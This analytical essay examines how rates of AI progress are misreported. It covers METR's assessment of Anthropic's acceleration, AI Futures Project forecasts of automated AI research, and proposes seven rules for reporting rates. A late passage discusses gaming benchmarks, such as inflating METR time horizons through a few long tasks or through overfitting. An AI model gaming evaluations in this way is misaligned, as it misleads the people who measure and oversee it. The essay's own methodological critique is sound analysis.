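- One company or one kind of task read as the whole field. "AI progress has doubled" rests on one company's results on well-specified tasks.
- A ratio drawn from an interval scale. Coast FM's report that AI becomes "twice as good" every seven months took a ratio that is valid for hours of work and applied it to ability, which has no known zero.
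- Overlapping gains multiplied together. *Situational Awareness* adds orders of magnitude of efficiency to those of compute, although part of the measured gain in efficiency appears only because compute grew.

The "80-fold" growth of Anthropic's revenue fits none of these, because writers kept the right unit and dropped the period.

Most of the errors arose when later writers repeated the original claims. OpenAI wrote about compute in 2018, METR about the length of tasks, and Epoch AI about the price of achieving a given score. The later writers replaced these quantities with the word "AI", so that a doubling of task length, for example, was reported as a doubling of AI.

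Going back to the original source helps, but not always, because some errors began there. Nadella did not at first say what was doubling. Aschenbrenner treated cheaper old capabilities and better new ones as the same gain. When the doubling time shrank by a fifth, METR described this as 20% faster progress.

The errors also don't always exaggerate. Two articles gave METR's original doubling time as about four months instead of seven, which hid most of the acceleration since then.

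### How long until AI is "100 times better"?

If a quantity grows by a factor *g* every year, it grows 100-fold in

years = log 100 / log *g* = 2 / log₁₀ *g*

The answer depends on what "better" refers to:

| Quantity | Growth factor | Years | Date, from December 2026 | What a 100-fold change would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price at fixed performance | 13x | 1.8 | September 2028 | The same exam score for a hundredth of the price |
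| Revenue, on Anthropic's longer trend | 10x | 2.0 | December 2028 | Anthropic earns $6.8 trillion a year |
| Time horizon | 10x | 2.0 | December 2028 | Tasks that take a person two years |
| Training compute | 4x | 3.3 | Spring 2030 | A training run of 5×10^28 FLOP |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 4.2 | Early 2031 | A model like Grok 4 for 5×10^24 FLOP |

The dates are more than two years apart, and the events have little in common. The first event could happen without any model improving, since someone only has to offer an old level of performance more cheaply.

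Even within one row, the estimated wait depends on how recently the level of performance was first reached. The price of a newly reached level falls 75x a year, which implies a wait of 1.1 years, while the price of a two-year-old level falls 4.7x a year, which implies a wait of three years. Multiplying overlapping gains makes the estimated wait too short. A forecaster who multiplied the 13-fold fall in price by a threefold gain in efficiency would get 39x a year and a wait of 15 months, but would count better algorithms twice, because they already account for a large part of the fall in price.

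Capability indexes cannot meaningfully show when AI will be 100 times as capable, because the answer depends on where each index sets its zero. The best public model scored 162.5 on the ECI in June, and 100 times that is 16,250. At 15 points a year, the industry would need about 1,070 years to reach that score. On the scale of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, which has a different zero, the same models improving at the same pace would need about 500 years.

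A forecaster could avoid this by converting points into task length. A 100-fold increase in time horizon is 6.6 doublings, or about 33 ECI points by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, which would take 2.2 years at the recent pace. This calculation is sensible, but it only forecasts task length in hours.

### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

In 2026, the AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has based its forecasts on several of these quantities. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's original model used METR's time horizon to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder would require, and horizons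 had begun to double faster.

By August the group was unhappy with that method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other measures, revenue and coding uplift, and preferred coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They extrapolate the doubling time of *u* − 1, where *u* is the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means no help. An increase from 1.1x to 1.2x raises *u* by only 9% but doubles *u* − 1. The new methods brought the group's dates forward only slightly.

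The large change came on November 10, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" (SAR) will arrive. A company with a SAR would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected a SAR soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now every member of the team thinks it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They name METR's assessment as the biggest reason.

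The measurement behind this change was the 1.9-fold rise in the slope of Anthropic's AECI. METR judged more broadly that progress had roughly doubled, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues used that judgement and guess to estimate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then kept only their model's simulated futures with a 1.7x speed-up from AI in November 2026. In the median one, a SAR arrives in February 2027.

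A test score became an index point, then a ratio of slopes, then a judgement about the general pace, then a share due to AI, and finally a date. Outsiders can check the earlier conversions much better than the later ones.

The last conversion is also fragile because, before METR's assessment, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. The February date therefore comes from a small and extreme part of the model's range of possible outcomes. Keeping only futures that also had a 1.2x speed-up in May makes the predicted date later. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why their model had been so far off.

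They also tried simpler methods, which extend other quantities:

| What the method extends | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Simulated futures with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent pace of progress, converted into "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
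| Labour uplift as staff report it | Mid-2028 |

The staff reports give the latest date, even though their 12x is the most dramatic number in METR's assessment. The methods' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share much of their data. Most use Anthropic's index, information from Anthropic about its own research, or both.

If METR's starting figure is too high, any figures derived from it are too high as well. METR's estimate falls from 1.9x to 1.4x when it includes models from all developers. If 1.4x is right, AI could not have sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 unless something else had slowed it down.

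### Disputes about the conversions

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its old trend implied, then under Ryan Greenblatt's weights algorithmic research would be 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast and overall progress 1.24 times as fast. This would be true even if AI helped researchers no more than before.

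Companies also have good reason to buy more chips for experiments when their researchers become more productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have increased this compute in proportion to the uplift, which reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. Forecasters need to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the added compute, because a company can give its staff a better model in a day, while a large data center takes years to build. This holds even if one also credits AI with the progress from the extra chips because it made them worth buying.

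Tadepalli also questions the size of the uplift. The same formulas imply that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to an uplift of about 1.3x.

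This comparison also mixes units. The 12x in Anthropic's polls is meant to describe the whole benefit of AI, while the 1.3x from OpenAI's question covers only the improvement since GPT-5.2, which was already useful. The 1.3x still makes the 12x harder to believe.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a measured figure from a pilot experiment, again for the difference between two models. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. If Opus 4.6 had already doubled a person's speed on this task, Fable 5 would bring the total to 3.6x. The experiment doesn't establish how much Opus 4.6 speeds people up, and a single task is weak evidence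 about a researcher's whole job.

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's evidence is much less relevant to this forecast, because it concerns AI research and mostly tasks with clear answers. As Tadepalli points out, many people with longer timelines accept that AI may soon automate AI research but doubt that such an AI would quickly master other fields, where useful data may be slow to collect.

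In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling without a serious shortage of chips rules out the most pessimistic views about compute, but a shortage could still slow research later. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

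People also forecast different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and notes that "timelines" may refer to an AI's abilities, its effects on the physical world or the point at which humans can no longer change course. Two forecasters who give different dates may therefore agree about the technology.

METR's assessment is a good reason to expect automated AI research sooner than previously thought, but it is much too uncertain to support choosing between February 2027 and mid-2028. Either date on its own mostly reflects which quantity the forecaster extrapolated.

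### Five headlines about one assessment

Headlines about METR's assessment also described different quantities. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) is closest to what METR measured. Bot Mutiny wrote that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, which is METR's broader judgement. AP's (2026) headline describes Anthropic as "rapidly accelerating AI development", and the article compares the pace with that of a year earlier. A reader could take this to mean that Anthropic now needs half as long to build a model.

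The other two headlines are about research. Lorica's is "AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI", and Cotra wrote that AI is "dramatically accelerating AI research right now". Both depend not only on the speed-up itself but also on METR's tentative view of what caused it.

Each headline is defensible, but combining them can lead to a false conclusion. A reader who takes "twice as quickly" from the AP and "speeding up the teams" from Lorica may conclude that AI makes Anthropic's researchers twice as fast. Cotra estimated that a doubling of progress corresponds to a labour uplift of around 10x, so the reader's figure for researchers here would be far too low.

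The articles are more careful than their headlines. Lorica and Bot Mutiny both give METR's range of estimates. EconoTimes adds that tuning to benchmarks, or unusually slow progress at Anthropic in earlier years, could have made the estimate too high. It also reports that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own.

### Do the measures rise together?

One could object that this precision matters little because the measures rise together. Developers who train with more compute usually get better scores, longer time horizons and more revenue. A journalist who confuses two of these quantities would still be right that AI is improving quickly.

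Good evidence supports this view. The ECI predicts time horizons well, and in Epoch AI's test, three of four capability measures had sped up since 2023. Epoch AI also points to several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more compute for answering and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so several measures should change at once. In the "100 times" example, price, revenue and task length give dates within three months of each other.

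The view holds for the general direction of progress and mostly for the ranking of models, but not for rates. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed while the AECI score rose by 22 points. Anthropic's revenue growth fell by two thirds within a quarter, while METR estimated that its models were still improving unusually fast. Zhu's two capability scales ranked models almost identically but gave very different yearly price declines.

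High correlations are weak evidence here because any two quantities that grow steadily are correlated, even if one grows three times as fast as the other. For example, a child's height and the price of a stamp are correlated because both rise for years, but neither is a sensible basis for forecasting the other.

The dates in the "100 times" example have also only recently become close. On METR's original trend, a 100-fold increase in task length would have taken almost four years. The price of a given level of performance was already falling about 13-fold a year, so a 100-fold fall would have taken 1.8 years. In early 2025, a forecaster who used the price trend to predict task length would have expected the 100-fold increase about two years earlier than METR's trend implied.

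## How to report a rate of AI progress

Most of these mistakes would be hard to make if writers gave a few more details about each rate. Seven rules cover what a reader needs to know before using a rate or comparing it with another.

1. Name the quantity and its unit. If a headline only mentions "AI" doubling, readers can't tell whether chips, task lengths or sales doubled.
2. Say whether the rate applies to the frontier or to a fixed level of performance. An existing score can become 13 times cheaper in the same year that the best model becomes more expensive to run.
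3. Give the period and the baseline. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times that of a year earlier, but its growth since the previous quarter was equivalent to only 4.6x a year.
4. For anything that grows by multiples, give the yearly factor, the doubling time and an interval. Readers who see the factor in one article and the doubling time in another may take them for two findings. Without an interval, they can't tell whether two rates really differ.
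5. Say which developers and tasks the figure covers, and whether it includes unreleased models. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic falls from 1.9x to 1.4x with every developer's models included.
6. State each conversion to another quantity, along with its assumptions. A reader who disagrees with an assumption can then redo the calculation.
7. Don't write "times better" about a scale without a true zero. Give points per year instead. It is still fine to compare two rates on such a scale, as METR did with Anthropic's index.

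Epoch AI published an estimate in 2024 that follows nearly all of these rules. The compute used to train notable models grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Only the doubling time is missing, which is 5.9 months, with an interval of 5.5 to 6.4 months. Faster growth means a shorter doubling time, so 4.6x a year corresponds to 5.5 months and 3.7x to 6.4 months.

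The same analysis also shows why intervals matter. Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4x a year for the period since February 2022, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. The data therefore fit a sharp slowdown or a dramatic acceleration, as well as the slight speedup that the estimates of 4.1x and 4.4x suggest on their own.

### Precedents

The rule about naming the quantity comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The standard definition of a *measurand*, given in the international vocabulary maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), is the "quantity intended to be measured". This may differ from the quantity that an instrument measures. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, an article about that vocabulary, concludes that analysts must decide what they will measure and state it at the beginning of any publication.

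One of the committee's examples is a steel rod, which is slightly longer at 23°C than at 20°C. An engineer who wants the length at 20°C can measure the rod at 23°C and calculate the correction. People who write about AI often have a benchmark score and want to know how useful a model is at work, but no one has a formula for converting one into the other, so they should name the benchmark the score comes from.

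Official statistics offer a precedent for separating change at the frontier from change at fixed performance. A quality-adjusted computer price index falls if this year's laptop costs the same as last year's but runs faster. *The Price of Progress* uses the same term, "quality-adjusted", for AI prices. The proposal to ask for this distinction in every claim about price, compute, efficiency or capability is new.

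Epoch AI's trends page is the best precedent for reporting growth in several forms, since it gives yearly factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude. Its intervals appear in longer analyses, so to follow the rule, writers would only need to put them next to the rate. The page also follows the rule about scales without a true zero. It reports that the best ECI score has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models, and gives no multiple or doubling time for the index itself.

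A confidence interval usually covers only some of the uncertainty, so it helps to report other reasonable analyses too. In its April test for acceleration, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. It used only record-setting models, only the main numbered releases from three companies, or the best result available on each day, either with or without interpolation between records. Its main conclusions held in all four.

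In March 2026, METR tried eleven other ways of relating task length to success and found that the reasonable ones changed Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. It also published a table giving the rough size of each main source of uncertainty. The choice of tasks, for example, often changes the estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

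The rule about baselines should also require both figures in a comparison to come from the same version of the method. According to the same note, METR had just corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. A writer who compared a new model's corrected horizon with an older model's uncorrected one would therefore have underestimated progress.

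Several researchers already say what their figures cover. Todd notes that the revenue totals exclude Google's Gemini, and METR published its estimates both with and without other developers' models. The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of developers. *The Price of Progress* cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5x a year on one mathematics benchmark, MATH 500, but only 3.2x a year on another, AIME 2024. Requiring a statement about unreleased models is a new proposal. Such a statement mattered less when companies released their best models soon after finishing them.

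METR's definition of effective compute is a good model for reporting conversions. It even specifies how many months a team has to adapt the old algorithms. Kwa (2026) is just as open about the step from code to research output. It states its assumptions and discloses that others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

Forecasts usually involve a chain of conversions, and publishing a complete list of them would be new. One conversion can affect the result more than all the others combined. According to METR's January note, changing a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which sets how quickly the growth of time horizons accelerates, can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

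### Five claims rewritten

The table applies the rules to five claims, each in shortened form.

| Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coast FM | AI gets twice as good about every seven months. | From 2019 to early 2025, the length of software task that leading AI models complete half the time doubled about every seven months (95% interval 5.5 to 7.9), or 3.4x a year. METR measures length by how long skilled people take. |
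| AP | Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago. | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have gained points on the company's own capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). With all developers' models included, METR's estimate is 1.4. |
| Roodman and Bye | The price of AI falls 13-fold a year. | Since 2023, the lowest price at which any model reaches a given score on five mathematics, science and game benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year, halving every 3.2 months. The fall is about 75-fold a year for newly reached scores and 4.7-fold two years later. |
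| Todd | Frontier AI revenue is growing 8x a year. | The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7x in 2025 and at a pace equivalent to 8x a year in early 2026. Part of the increase reflects the growing share of Anthropic, which was already growing about 10x a year. |
| Anthropic | Engineers merge 8 times as much code. | Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. This makes researchers about 2.8 times as productive if coding took half their time, new code is worth as much per line as old code, and AI helps with nothing else. |

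The rewritten price claim gives a spread instead of an interval because Roodman and Bye's summary has no interval for the 13-fold figure. The spread shows that the rate depends on the age of the score, so the spread, unlike an interval, would remain even if Epoch AI had perfect data.

The claim about Anthropic's index has no doubling time because an index score can't meaningfully double.

The new versions are several times as long as the old ones. An article needs the full version only once, preferably near the top, and can use a shorter form after that.

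### A version for headlines

A headline has room for one rule, which is to replace "AI" with the thing that changed. If there is space for a little more, the most useful additions are whose models or money the figure describes and since when. For the five claims, that gives:

- Software tasks AI can finish double in length every seven months
- Anthropic's AI gains test points nearly twice as fast as before October 2025
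- Price of matching an older AI score falls 13-fold a year
- AI firms' revenue growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises
- Anthropic staff merge eight times as much code as in 2021–2024

These headlines leave out a lot. For example, the one about software tasks omits that models fail half the time on tasks of the stated length. But a reader who sees only the headline will at least remember the right quantity.

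Some news sites already write this way. TechSpot's headline used "the cost of AI performance", which is one word longer than "the price of AI" in the Tom's Hardware headline. TechSpot also explains in its summary that Epoch AI looked at models that meet a set performance level and did not measure an average price.

### Objections

The rules allow one number per claim, as the headlines show, but they can't produce a single number for AI as a whole. Editors may object that the public needs one, but people manage without one in other subjects. Weather forecasts, for example, give temperature, wind and rain separately, with no overall figure.

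The right number also depends on the question. A company planning next year's budget needs the price of a finished task, while a regulator worried about automated research needs the progress speed-up. The ECI probably gives the best general figure, but "14 points a year" means little to readers who don't know the index. A writer can explain it by comparing two models that readers may have used, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are 20 points apart.

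Readers often ignore intervals. The January METR note says that many people overstate the precision of time horizons and adds, about the very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.5, that "we mean those error bars". Writers can make an interval harder to miss by rounding the estimate. It is more honest to write "about five hours, but possibly anywhere from two to twenty" than "4 hours 49 minutes", even if the precise version comes with an interval in brackets.

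It also helps to report a number that depends less on the interval. METR's doubling time barely changed in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Journalists tend to report the latest model's horizon, which is less reliable than the doubling time.

Rules for reporting intervals don't address errors that the intervals leave out. METR's confidence intervals, for example, treat the human times as exact. METR suggested in its March note that correcting for errors in those times could shorten the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Readers can't learn this from the published intervals, which is why METR's separate table of uncertainties is useful.

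Gaming is a more serious objection. Once a measure becomes standard, developers have a reason to train for it, and a limit on perplexity would even give them a reason to score badly. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from late 2025, points out that success on a few tasks of eight hours or more can greatly raise a model's time horizon, whether the success comes from skill, luck or overfitting.

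A few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon a lot. In METR's data, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 40% shorter without the public tasks, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research problems. On several of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time and its predecessor succeeded half the time or less. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at similar problems elsewhere, so these results are not evidence of cheating.

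Benchmarks can also overstate progress without any cheating. As the January note explains, developers can train models on any task that a computer can grade, so models get far more practice at those tasks than at the other work people do.

The rules reduce the problem because they don't make any single measure the standard, so a developer gains less by training for one. They also require writers to name the tasks, which lets others check whether a gain appears on other tasks. But a company can follow all seven rules and still choose whichever quantity grew fastest that quarter. Journalists and regulators can best guard against this by asking for the same quantity every time, and asking why if a company switches.

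Companies keep much of the important data secret. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a legitimate concern, and reporting rules can't force a company to publish anything.

Writers who rely on private data can still tell readers that information has been withheld. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose that the company had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Any claim based on private data should come with a similar statement, even if only a sentence long.

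A company can also usually publish an estimate without the data behind it. When Anthropic wrote in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2, its private central estimate was just under 2, according to Brinsa. Readers would have learned much more from that estimate with a range, and publishing it would hardly have helped a competitor train a model.

When an estimate includes unreleased models, a second estimate that excludes them gives outsiders a figure they can compare with public benchmark results. METR's estimate of 1.7 for Anthropic's speed-up, for example, excludes unreleased models. Outsiders still have to trust METR that the speed-up has lasted, because the public models alone aren't enough to show whether it has.
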